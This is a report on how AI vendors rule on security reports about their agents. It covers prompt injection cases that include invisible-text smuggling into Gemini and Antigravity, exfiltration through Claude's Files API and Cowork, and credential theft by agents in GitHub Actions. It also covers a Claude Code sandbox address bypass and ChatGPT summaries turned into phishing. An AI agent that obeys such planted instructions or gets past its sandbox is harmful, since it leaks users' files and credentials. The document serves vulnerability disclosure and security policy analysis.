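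The principle doesn't explain the rewards either. A backdoor that survives reinstallation and works under the strictest settings Mindgard could find seems at least as serious as the flaw Pillar found. Google told Mindgard that it pays only for the first report of a flaw, and that it would check whether its staff already knew about this one. If they did, that could explain the difference, but researchers couldn't verify it. Timing may also have mattered, since Mindgard reported its flaw one day after the launch, when Google was still documenting the first problems, and Pillar reported seven weeks later.

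Three reports are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but they suggest that a researcher should test an attack under the product's strictest settings and put the result near the top of the report.

### Gemini and text that people cannot see

Google has not softened every refusal. It said it won't fix Gemini's susceptibility to ASCII smuggling, a technique in which an attacker writes instructions that a model can read but a person cannot see. The instructions use invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that computers use to represent text. Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail found that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had protections, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025).

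FireTail reported the Gemini flaw to Google on September 18, 2025, and received a "no action" response, according to Cybersecurity News. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person) and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

The refusal makes some sense, because anyone who can send a calendar invitation can also put a visible lie in it, and removing invisible characters wouldn't stop that. The refusal also fits Google's bounty rules, under which the company judges an injection by its effect on a victim's data or account.

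But users can't notice the lie when the text is invisible. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, Markopoulos, writing as vict0ni, describes sending a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting." Because of hidden text, Gemini read it out as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the organizer's name and the meeting link, and the victim did not have to accept the invitation first. Even a suspicious user who checked the calendar would see nothing wrong with the event.

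The claim that the attack can "only" lead to social engineering was soon contradicted. In November, Rehberger hid invisible instructions in a source code file, and Antigravity's agent followed them and ran commands without anyone having to trick the developer into approving anything. According to Embrace The Red, Google had not addressed the weakness in the Gemini models since Rehberger first reported it, when the chatbot was still called Bard, so every product built on Gemini inherited it.

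Developers are supposed to catch hostile instructions by reviewing code, but they can't review text that is hidden from them. Google could answer that the dangerous part of the Antigravity attack was the agent's power to run commands, and that the hidden text was only the delivery mechanism. Thacker makes this distinction, and it is fair. But Google could not easily argue that a defense against hidden text was impractical, because other companies' chatbots already had protections.

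### Anthropic reverses itself on the Files API

Anthropic reversed an out-of-scope ruling after five days in October 2025. Claude had recently become able to connect to the internet from the sandbox where it runs code. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited it to a short list of approved sites, including Anthropic's own API, the service through which other programs use Claude. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how a hostile document could make Claude upload a user's private conversation to the attacker's Anthropic account through that service's Files API.

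Rehberger reported this on October 25. Within an hour, the report was closed as "explicitly out of scope" on the grounds that it was a model safety issue. Rehberger objected, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." The flaw also had a conventional fix that did not depend on the model resisting hostile text. The sandbox could have refused connections to any account except the user's own.

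On October 30, Anthropic confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and that the report should have stayed open, blaming a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek reported that the correction came after Rehberger had published. Publicity may not have been necessary, but a researcher who had quietly accepted the first answer would have had no reason to expect a second. Like Microsoft's first answer on Follina, the closure seems to have been a mistake rather than a considered judgment about risk.

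Anthropic had corrected the ruling, but files could still be stolen the same way through at least one other product. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the security company PromptArmor used the same upload service to steal files through Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with folders on a user's computer. Anthropic had advised users to "avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information". PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to organize their desktops with Cowork, and many of them presumably keep such files there.

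### Rewards without an announcement

Even when a vendor agrees that a flaw is a vulnerability, it may not publish a notice. An AI agent running in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated pipelines, may read text that outsiders write, such as the title of a proposed change, while also having access to the project's passwords and access keys. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) showed that an outsider could make three companies' agents reveal those credentials on GitHub itself. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped test the Google and GitHub agents.

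BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the dates of the reports. The vendors' responses come from Guan's account and from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*:

| Agent | Reported | Reward | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | October 17, 2025 | $100 | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
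| Google's Gemini CLI Action | October 29, 2025 | $1,337 | Gave the model more instructions about safe behavior |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | February 8, 2026 | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

Anthropic's response is the hardest to reconcile with that silence. The company asked Guan whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens, and after Guan confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4, as it might for any other vulnerability. Yet Anthropic also stated that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limitation is surprising in a product that reviews proposed code for security problems, since attackers can be expected to submit some of that code.

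Anthropic has a reasonable defense. When someone proposes a change from their own copy of a project, GitHub by default does not give the pipeline access to the project's secrets. An outsider can use this attack only if the project's owner has chosen a riskier setup, and Anthropic could expect such owners to take precautions. Guan acknowledges the default but notes that some projects do give these pipelines access.

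The $100 reward equals what Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy offers for a report that leads the company to document a risk. The payment came six months before that policy, so the match may be a coincidence, but it fits what Anthropic mostly did.

GitHub first closed Guan's report as "informative", saying that it could not reproduce the attack and that the problem was "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". Guan replied with parts of Copilot's own code, including a filter meant to keep credentials away from the agent's commands. The filter was strong evidence that GitHub had not intended the agent to see those credentials.

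GitHub reopened the report and paid, but it still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". BestHub lists a fix on March 4, 2026, but in the reply that Guan quotes, GitHub was still looking for ways to restrict access, so it is unclear how much GitHub changed. With a public advisory, customers would have known which account was right.

The other two repairs were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent kept the same tools after the change, so the model could still do as much damage if someone hijacked it. Anthropic blocked the command used in the demonstration. Guan believes another common command would reveal the same credentials, but did not attempt a full bypass after the change. Customers would be safer if they limited the agent to the few tools it needs, but they won't see why that matters unless they know about the problem.

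### Two accounts of a sandbox repair

Guan's next dispute with Anthropic was about whether the company had quietly fixed a flaw that both sides recognized. Claude Code's network sandbox is supposed to connect only to sites the user has approved. Guan found that an attacker could disguise a forbidden address so that the sandbox allowed it, because the sandbox's filter and the operating system read the address differently. Combined with prompt injection, this could let an attacker steal a developer's credentials. When Guan reported the flaw, Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate.

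SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* gives both accounts. They differ on the version that ended the problem:

| | Guan's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaw first | Guan found it independently and reported it | Anthropic's security team found it before receiving the report |
| When the repair arrived | In version 2.1.90, in April 2026, around the time of the report | In public code on March 27, then in version 2.1.88 on March 31 |
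| What the report added | A flaw that deserved a CVE and a mention in the release notes | Nothing new, because Anthropic had already released the fix when the report arrived on April 3 |

If Anthropic's dates are right, "duplicate" was a fair label. Researchers usually have to take a vendor's word that its own staff found something first, but here the change was in a public code repository before Guan sent the report.

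The dates do not justify the lack of an announcement. According to Guan, the flaw had been present since the sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025. Even by Anthropic's timeline, users were exposed for more than five months. Anthropic also published the repair without an advisory. For four days, anyone who studied the code could have learned about the weakness, while ordinary users had neither the new version nor a warning.

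The disagreement over versions is also a practical problem, because a company running version 2.1.88 is safe according to Anthropic but vulnerable according to Guan. One of the main purposes of an advisory is to settle such questions.

An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did get a CVE, but many users would still have missed it. Another researcher found that when a user set the sandbox to block all outside connections, it allowed them all. Anthropic fixed this on November 26, 2025. It assigned CVE-2025-66479 to a software library inside Claude Code, not to Claude Code itself. Guan complained that most Claude Code users don't know the library by name, and that nobody warned them that the sandbox had been off.

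The assignment was technically sensible, since the faulty code was in the library and other products might use it. But a security team that tracks its installed products by name could easily overlook the record. Anthropic could have named both the library and the product in the advisory.

### Permiso's three answers from OpenAI

The security company Permiso had trouble learning what OpenAI had decided. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes how text hidden in a web page could affect ChatGPT when a user asked it to summarize the page. The text could make ChatGPT add a false security alert to the summary, with a working link to the attacker's website. It could also make ChatGPT display a QR code, which would take the user to a website on a phone, away from the computer's protections. ChatGPT loaded such images automatically, which gave the attacker the user's internet address, the browser type and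 the time of the summary.

Permiso reported this through OpenAI's Bugcrowd program on April 29, 2026. The next day, OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible" because it didn't have enough detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on May 1, with screenshots and clearer steps. The program marked it "Not Applicable" and later reclassified it as a duplicate of an earlier report. On May 7, Permiso asked for clarification about the wider impact. Its timeline lists no reply, and Permiso published on May 29.

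The first answer was reasonable, and Permiso responded properly by sending more evidence. The last two answers are harder to interpret together. "Not Applicable" suggested that OpenAI saw nothing to fix, but OpenAI might have accepted the earlier report, rejected it or still been investigating it. Permiso had no access to that report, so it could not tell whether a fix was coming or whether waiting would protect anyone.

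Permiso's case was also weaker than those involving stolen credentials. Vendors often exclude attacks that only influence a model's output, and a user still had to follow the link or scan the code. The leaked browser details were much less sensitive than the email contents that EchoLeak exposed through a similar image. OpenAI could have had good reasons to reject the report, but Permiso would have had to guess which one applied.

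Thirty days is a shorter wait than usual. But disclosure deadlines are meant to give a vendor time to prepare a fix, and OpenAI had closed the report without telling Permiso that it was preparing one.

### What users lose without a CVE

Many companies use scanners that check their installed software against lists of known vulnerabilities. If a flaw has no CVE, a scanner will usually miss it, and the security team has no record to track. The Next Web notes that a missing CVE is especially dangerous for customers who stay on an older version, as teams often do in automated pipelines so that an unexpected update doesn't break their work.

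Updating the software may not be enough, because an access key that an attacker has already copied will keep working until someone replaces it. Guan found that Claude's stolen credentials could also appear in a pipeline's logs, which people seldom read. A customer who received a repaired version without learning of the flaw would have no reason to search those logs or replace the keys.

It is hard to say how many agent flaws vendors have fixed without a CVE. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community that publishes guidance on AI security, produces regular round-ups of incidents and attacks. Its report for January 1 to April 11, 2026, is "not designed to be an exhaustive report", and the one for the second quarter covers six selected cases. The third-quarter report includes CVE references "where available". These round-ups can alert security teams to attacks that never received a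 CVE, but they are too selective to show what share of flaws went without one.

One of vendors' reasons for not issuing CVEs is that prompt injection, which The Next Web describes as a gray zone, fits the CVE system poorly. For example, an advisory that tells customers to install version 5 could mislead them if a reworded attack still works on that version, though the vendor can warn them of this in the advisory.

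In the GitHub Actions case, Anthropic said it had not designed the tool to resist this kind of attack, and GitHub said it already knew about the limitation. These may be good reasons for a small reward, but they are poor reasons for withholding a warning. Customers most need a warning when a product isn't built to resist an attack, or when the vendor has known about a danger for some time and hasn't removed it.

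The best reason is that customers may not need to do anything, which is the reason Microsoft gave for its cloud services until 2024. If OpenAI changes how ChatGPT displays images, for example, everyone gets the new version at once. The argument does not apply to Claude Code or to an agent in a customer's own pipeline, where the customer chooses the version, the tools and the credentials.

The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion piece, accuses AI companies of leaving security to IT departments and users while urging businesses to use AI for everything. That criticism is too harsh on companies that reopened reports, paid researchers and changed their products. But a vendor that leaves part of the protection to its customers has to tell them what to protect against, and few customers who installed the product months earlier will see a new paragraph in the documentation.

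## What do vendors and researchers gain from each label?

A vendor usually saves money by calling a flaw intended behavior, and a researcher usually gains by calling it a vulnerability. These incentives can influence their judgment even when both are honest. A simple model shows when the vendor's savings leave other people worse off.

### The vendor's choice as a calculation

Suppose a vendor can either accept a report and fix the flaw, or reject it and leave the product alone. If it accepts, it pays for the fix (F) and the bounty (B), and it gets bad publicity (P). F includes any sales the vendor loses because the fix makes the product less convenient.

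If it rejects the report, someone may exploit the flaw. Let p be the chance over the next year of an attack that the fix would have prevented, and L the total loss from that attack. The vendor bears only a share of the loss, s, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. Rejection is therefore cheaper for the vendor when:

s × p × L < F + B + P

The calculation is different for everyone together. The whole loss now counts, but the bounty drops out because the researcher gains what the vendor pays. Publicity mostly drops out too, if customers who leave simply take their money to a rival. Rejection is dearer for everyone together when p × L is greater than F. Both conditions hold when the expected loss falls in this range:

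F < p × L < (F + B + P) / s

The smaller the vendor's share, the wider the range. The following numbers for variant (a) of the inbox example, in which the assistant forwards a contract without asking, are invented:

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---:|
| Fix (F) | $400,000 |
| Bounty (B) | $10,000 |
| Bad publicity (P) | $90,000 |
| Chance of an attack (p) | 10% |
| Total loss from an attack (L) | $20 million |
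| Vendor's share of the loss (s) | 15% |

Accepting the report costs this vendor $500,000. Rejecting it leads to an expected loss of $2 million, of which the vendor bears $300,000, so the vendor saves $200,000 by rejecting. The fix would have cost everyone together $400,000, so rejection leaves them an expected $1.6 million worse off. Accepting would be cheaper for the vendor only if it bore more than 25% of the loss.

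Rejecting a vulnerability report can also be right for everyone. If the chance of an attack were 1%, the expected loss would be $200,000, and a $400,000 fix would be a waste.

The bounty hardly matters in this example, because even with no bounty and no bad publicity, the fix would cost the vendor more than its share of the loss. The cost of redesigning a product is a more plausible motive for rejecting reports than the one researchers sometimes suspect, which is to avoid paying rewards.

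Publication can change the vendor's decision. The vendor can no longer avoid bad publicity by rejecting the report, more attackers know about the flaw, and customers are more likely to blame a vendor that was warned. If publication raised both the chance of an attack and the vendor's share of the losses to 20%, rejecting the report would cost the vendor $800,000 and accepting it would cost $410,000. The vendor would then reverse its decision and accept the report, as Microsoft did with Follina, but users would face twice the risk until the fix arrived.

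The model also explains why a silent fix appeals to vendors, since it protects users from future attacks and avoids publicity. It omits vendors' reasonable worry that accepting one prompt injection as a vulnerability may commit them to accepting many similar ones.

### Why the vendor's share is often small

Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. They write that systems are especially likely to fail when "the person guarding them is not the person who suffers".

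Their best-known example is bank fraud. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with claiming that their cash machines were secure and that any customer who complained was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argue that staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

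A vendor that can end any complaint by calling the flaw "intended behavior" risks the same carelessness. If it routinely dismisses reports, it may stop learning how likely an attack is, and may end up with larger losses of its own. This goes beyond the model, which assumes the vendor always knows the chance of an attack.

Competition does not necessarily correct this. Anderson and Moore compare the software market to a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers can tell them apart, so buyers won't pay $2,000 for a car that may be bad. Owners of good cars then don't sell, and the price falls to around $1,000. Software buyers can't easily judge security either, so a vendor that spends more on security can't charge more for it. A company choosing an AI agent has the same difficulty, and rulings that leave no CVE or advisory make it worse.

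A vendor trying to dominate a new market needs other companies to build on its platform, and strict security makes that harder. Anderson and Moore therefore expect such vendors to neglect security at first. Vendors of agents that run other companies' extensions fit this description well.

A vendor that sells its agents to banks and hospitals, or advertises its concern for safety, has more to lose from a publicized theft than a vendor of free software does.

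### Does publication lead to fixes?

There is fairly good evidence that public disclosure makes vendors of conventional software fix flaws faster. Anderson and Moore cite a quantitative study by Arora and colleagues that found this effect. The study also found that attacks increased, but reported vulnerabilities fell over time.

Eric Rescorla made the main argument against disclosure. If a program has very many hidden flaws, removing one hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another. Attackers also learn from patches and advisories. Publishing a flaw is then worthwhile only if someone else would probably have found it. Andy Ozment found that people tend to rediscover flaws in FreeBSD, an operating system, which weakens the argument in that case.

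For agents, Rescorla's reasoning fits the endless possible wordings of a prompt injection better than the smaller number of ways data can leave a product.

Kenna Security (2020), which sells vulnerability management, studied 473 exploited flaws with the Cyentia Institute and concluded that publishing working attack code before a patch existed did not make companies feel more urgency to fix the problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues. Kenna's study concerned the security of corporate networks, and publicity may lead vendors to write patches sooner without leading customers to install them sooner. Releasing attack code is also different from announcing that a flaw exists.

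### What researchers stand to gain

Many of the researchers in disputes over agent flaws work for companies that sell security products or services. Their findings advertise the company's skill, especially when they are alarming. These companies also judge how serious their own findings are, and both LayerX's severity score and OX Security's server count were too high or poorly supported.

A company that exaggerates should eventually damage its reputation, but most readers can't check a headline's claims, just as most buyers can't check a product's security. A company's interest in exaggerating is a reason to verify its numbers and scores, but it doesn't make the attack less real.

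A security company can even benefit when a vendor rejects its report and calls the behavior intended. The company can then announce that the danger remains, which makes a better story and a better reason to buy protection than a flaw the vendor has already fixed.

Independent researchers gain much less from a refusal. They lose the bounty, and a "not applicable" ruling can lower their reputation on the platform. HackerOne paid researchers $89.1 million in bounties from July 2025 through June 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, reports that valid AI vulnerability reports rose 222% while the number of programs covering AI doubled over two years. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, expects routine flaws to pay less as automated tools make them easier to find. Independent researchers therefore have more reason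 to look for unusual flaws, including those that depend on what a product is supposed to do. Those flaws are also the most likely to end in a dispute about intent.

### What safe harbors cover in 2026

Researchers also need some assurance that a vendor will not sue them. A safe harbor is a vendor's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. HackerOne (2026) introduced one for AI research on January 20, 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorized, exempt that testing from some restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorized work.

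This is a real improvement, because much AI testing looks like misuse. But it has several gaps:

- **Companies must choose it.** HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default in new programs, but each company has to opt in to the AI version.
- **It covers only the company's own systems.** The assistant in the inbox example might read mail from another company's service, and the assistant's vendor cannot authorize tests of that service.
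- **It does not widen a bounty program's scope.** A researcher may be safe from a lawsuit and still have the report closed as intended behavior.
- **It does not bind prosecutors.** In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

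Vendors also differ on who decides whether research was in good faith. HackerOne thinks the company should not decide alone, and that both sides should look to common standards if they disagree. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), the safe harbor applies if Anthropic decides, in its "sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort. The policy also excludes "adversarial testing of our models" from the vulnerabilities it covers. A researcher who tests whether a hostile email can hijack Claude might reasonably be unsure whether the safe harbor applies, even though Anthropic has accepted some reports of this kind.

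A legal promise does little for a researcher who has lost access to the product. The Federation of American Scientists points out that research on generative AI usually requires an account, which the company can restrict. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. HackerOne's framework addresses part of that problem, but only at companies that adopt it.

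New state laws have not filled these gaps. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, and none of the ten restricts researchers or gives them a safe harbor. Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for researchers, infers an indirect risk that developers with a duty to reduce cyberattacks may make their models refuse more security-related requests, including those from people with permission to test a system. Connecticut's law partly avoids this by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization.

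### When a report costs almost nothing to write

A vendor may reject too many reports because it bears only part of the loss from an attack, and researchers may send too many because someone else has to check them.

In another invented example, a report has a 1% chance of earning $5,000, so it is worth $50 on average. A researcher who needs $500 worth of time to write it will not bother. If an AI tool can write it for $5, the researcher profits on average by sending it and a hundred more like it. At $150 per check, the vendor then spends an average of $15,000 to find one real flaw. That may be worthwhile if the flaw is serious, but the researcher has a reason to send the reports either way.

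Wordfence pays researchers for reports of flaws in WordPress software. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), published by the company, reports that the share of submissions made with some help from AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring. These figures rely on researchers' own statements, but Wordfence gave them no financial reason to lie.

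Many of the additional reports are valid. In April 2026, HackerOne announced that submissions had grown 76% in a year, while the share it confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%. For every 100 reports a year earlier, triagers had 176, of which about 44 were exploitable, up from about 25. Companies have not kept up with the valid reports, and HackerOne says the number still open rose 131% from 2024 to 2026, even though the average time to resolve a critical finding fell 61%.

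Some programs have fared worse. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) notes that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities in curl's bounty program fell from more than 15% to below 5% by 2025. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, thinks both good and bad reports have increased about tenfold, though this is an impression and much higher than HackerOne's figure. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) points out that companies designed their triage queues never to miss a real flaw, and that this approach is now failing.

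In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a maintainer known as defnull describes a common kind of bad report, in which the reporter assumes a break-in has already happened and presents its normal consequences as a new flaw. One reporter warned that attackers could run code on a server if they first obtained the secret key that protects its cookies. Another assumed that someone had placed a link to a sensitive file in a public folder, and complained that the public could then read the file.

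Vendors could describe many agent reports in the same way. The calendar attack on Claude Desktop, for example, required a user who had installed a tool for running commands and turned off its prompts. But defnull's own checklist helps distinguish the cases. It includes giving realistic examples of how the conditions could arise and checking whether the documentation is clear and the defaults are secure. Leaking a secret key is a separate security failure, whereas receiving a calendar invitation from a stranger is normal use and turning off prompts is an option the vendor provides.

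### How volume leads to broad exclusions

To check an agent report properly, a triager must set up the agent, connect its tools and run the attack several times. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this takes two hours and that a triager who works 40 hours a week receives 20 reports in that time. If the number of reports grows by 76%, to about 35, the triager can no longer check them all. Matching a report to a list of exclusions takes perhaps five minutes, so the triager could keep up by dismissing 16 reports that way.

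Vendors are therefore tempted to exclude broad categories of reports. These exclusions especially affect reports of agent flaws, which take the longest to check and whose validity often depends on details. If a dismissed report turns out to be real, users again bear most of the loss.

Projects can also save time by limiting who can report. Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, received more than 30 reports in a month over the 2025 holidays. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), the project began requiring a minimum "signal", a score based on how a researcher's past reports fared. In February 2026 it stopped taking HackerOne reports from newcomers, though they can still contact the security team through a chat service.

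Apple's cap on how many reports a researcher could have open delayed the report of a serious flaw. Anyone who reached the cap had to wait 30 days. Bynario, a seven-person security company, reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, TechSpot reports, and the cap at first blocked it from submitting five of them. Bynario's findings included a macOS attack worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Researchers can ask Apple for a higher cap, and Apple has since contacted Bynario. But a cap on the number of reports penalizes productive researchers as well as careless ones.

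GitHub (2026) chose a less severe limit. Since July 27, researchers without enough signal can make up to four submissions to its public program while they establish a record. GitHub also introduced a permanent invitation-only tier with higher rewards:

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
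| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers qualify for the higher tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. This rewards quality over quantity, but it also gives researchers more to lose from a disputed ruling. A newcomer whose first agent report is ruled "intended behavior" loses the reward, one of four chances to build a record, and progress toward a tier that pays three to four times as much.

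Earlier in 2026, GitHub responded to the volume of reports with stricter rules on what qualifies. One required a working demonstration of real harm, which excludes speculative reports without GitHub having to decide in advance what the product should do.

In the same announcement, GitHub listed scenarios that it considers mainly the user's responsibility. They include prompt injection through content that the user chose to give an AI tool, on the grounds that "the user decided to trust that content". GitHub acknowledged that reports about these scenarios are often well written and technically accurate, so the exclusion removes accurate reports as well as careless ones.

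GitHub has a reasonable case for the exclusion because it hosts more than 600 million repositories and cannot vouch for them all. But one of its examples is a user "asking an AI tool to analyze untrusted code", and people often ask for an analysis because they do not trust the code. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers the inbox example. The user never sought out the stranger's email, which suggests that it shouldn't, but did ask the assistant to read everything in the inbox.

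### When Anthropic reports other people's flaws

Anthropic both receives vulnerability reports and sends them. It uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, and had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects by November 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, to Anthropic's knowledge, patched 629.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the terms for these reports. They differ from the Anthropic bounty policy of May 2026, which covers reports about its own products:

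| | Flaws Anthropic finds in others' software | Flaws others find in Anthropic's products |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the report | Outside firms confirm many findings; Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer on severity | Anthropic, at its "sole discretion" |
| Required evidence | Generally, review by a human researcher | Validation by the researcher and a working demonstration |
| When details can become public | After 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others, or once a patch exists; 90 days for reports made before January 1, 2027 | After written confirmation from Anthropic, with no deadline |
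| If the recipient does not respond | After 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator, then publishes at the deadline | Anthropic promises an acknowledgment within three business days but sets out no next step |

Both policies give the product's owner the most say over how serious a flaw is, and Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Both are also meant to limit the burden of machine-written reports. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings, and it closes theoretical AI-written reports about its own products. Its record on checking is mixed, since 3,225 of its reports went out without review by an outside firm, some of them because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

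Anthropic counts a finding as a "true positive" if an outside firm confirms it, even if the maintainer later declines to fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model. Anthropic rejected LayerX's report about Claude Desktop for the same reason. This difference is less serious than it looks, because the outside firms make their count before the maintainers have ruled, and Anthropic calls the count only one proxy for impact and considers patches a more reliable measure. Most of the CVEs it lists also concern conventional mistakes, such as writing outside the intended area of memory, which people seldom disagree about.

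The difference in deadlines is harder to explain. Anthropic could argue that agent flaws take longer to repair and that early publication would endanger its users. Maintainers of open-source software could say the same, and many have far fewer staff. Anthropic's outbound policy addresses these concerns by allowing extensions and letting the company adjust deadlines for unusually complex repairs. Anthropic could offer researchers a deadline with the same exceptions.

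Anthropic does support openness in other ways. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company allowed partners using Mythos, a powerful model for finding vulnerabilities, to share their findings with other companies, regulators, the media or the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms. In its bounty policy, Anthropic also affirms researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the policy does not specify whether closing a report as intended behavior counts as the written confirmation that researchers must wait for. Anthropic did not object when OX Security said it would publish its findings on MCP, but researchers could not have been sure of that beforehand from the policy.

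## Could an independent body decide instead?

Vendors and researchers both have a stake in how a flaw is labeled, so some researchers want to send disputed reports to people with less at stake. The CVE Program's appeals process does this, but only to decide whether a flaw gets an identifier. Newer proposals cover all kinds of AI flaws. One would create a panel to rule on disputes, and others would mainly get reports to the right people.

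### An appeal to a panel

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that vendors should not decide alone whether a reported flaw is real, especially when nobody else can check. They propose judging reports against a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and performance. The card would cover the whole product, including any filters around the model, and would state the product's intent (what it is for) and scope (its limits and known problems). A flaw would then be any unexpected behavior outside that intent and scope.

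A dispute would go through these steps:

1. The researcher submits examples of the product's behavior and argues that they contradict the card.
2. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim.
3. The vendor decides whether the behavior is in scope and violates the intent. It can also ask for more data, or reject the report because the examples are a biased sample.
4. If the vendor rejects the report for any reason, the researcher can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators.
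5. The panel can ask the vendor for the data behind its refusal and examine it privately. If the data does not refute the report, the panel recognizes the flaw, and the vendor has to start addressing it.

A private examination by an independent panel would have helped Mindgard and Permiso, who couldn't check whether Google and OpenAI already knew about the flaws they reported. The panel could read the earlier report and check whether it described the same flaw, without showing it to anyone else.

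The weak point is that the vendor writes the card. One example scope statement from Cattell and colleagues says that a model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. If the inbox assistant's vendor wrote that, the panel would have to reject a report about the stolen contract.

Their partial answer is a "common use" clause. Once a certain share of users or number of deployments relies on a product for some purpose, that purpose comes into scope even if the vendor never listed it. The vendor would review this regularly, perhaps every quarter. If a report concerns an unlisted use, the panel first decides whether the use is common, then assesses the harm and asks the vendor about technical constraints. It can recommend treating the flaw as in scope, updating the card or adding temporary protections. It can also decide that the public needs to know about a problem that remains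 out of scope.

This clause would limit what a vendor can achieve with a disclaimer. For example, if most business customers connect Copilot to confidential email despite Microsoft's warning about sensitive information, a panel could treat that as a common use and judge Copilot accordingly. But Cattell and colleagues do not set the threshold, and usually only the vendor would have the usage figures.

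Their approach to evidence also needs adjusting for agents. They point out that users expect a model to make some mistakes, so a spam filter that misses one email doesn't have a flaw, but they accept that a few kinds of failure are intolerable even once. Variant (d) of the inbox example, in which the attack works in one run out of twenty, belongs with those failures. A card might accurately state that the assistant resists 95% of attacks, but an attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

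### One form for many recipients

A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' agents currently has to report it to each company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a shared center to coordinate such reports. In 2026, Longpre and a larger group presented FLARE-AI, a working tool for part of that coordination.

Besides comparing 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. The experts included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and three from bug bounty platforms. The group identified five problems:

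- Researchers have trouble finding the reporting channels.
- The channels differ on which flaws they accept and how they classify them.
- They ask for different information. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields and the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI, has 53.
- Recipients seldom pass reports on. The group found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
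- Few channels explain what to do about material that is illegal even to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine the rest of the form, which has six required fields and up to 30 in all. A "yes" to the third question ends the submission and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the researcher can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. The report is machine-readable, so recipients don't have to retype it.

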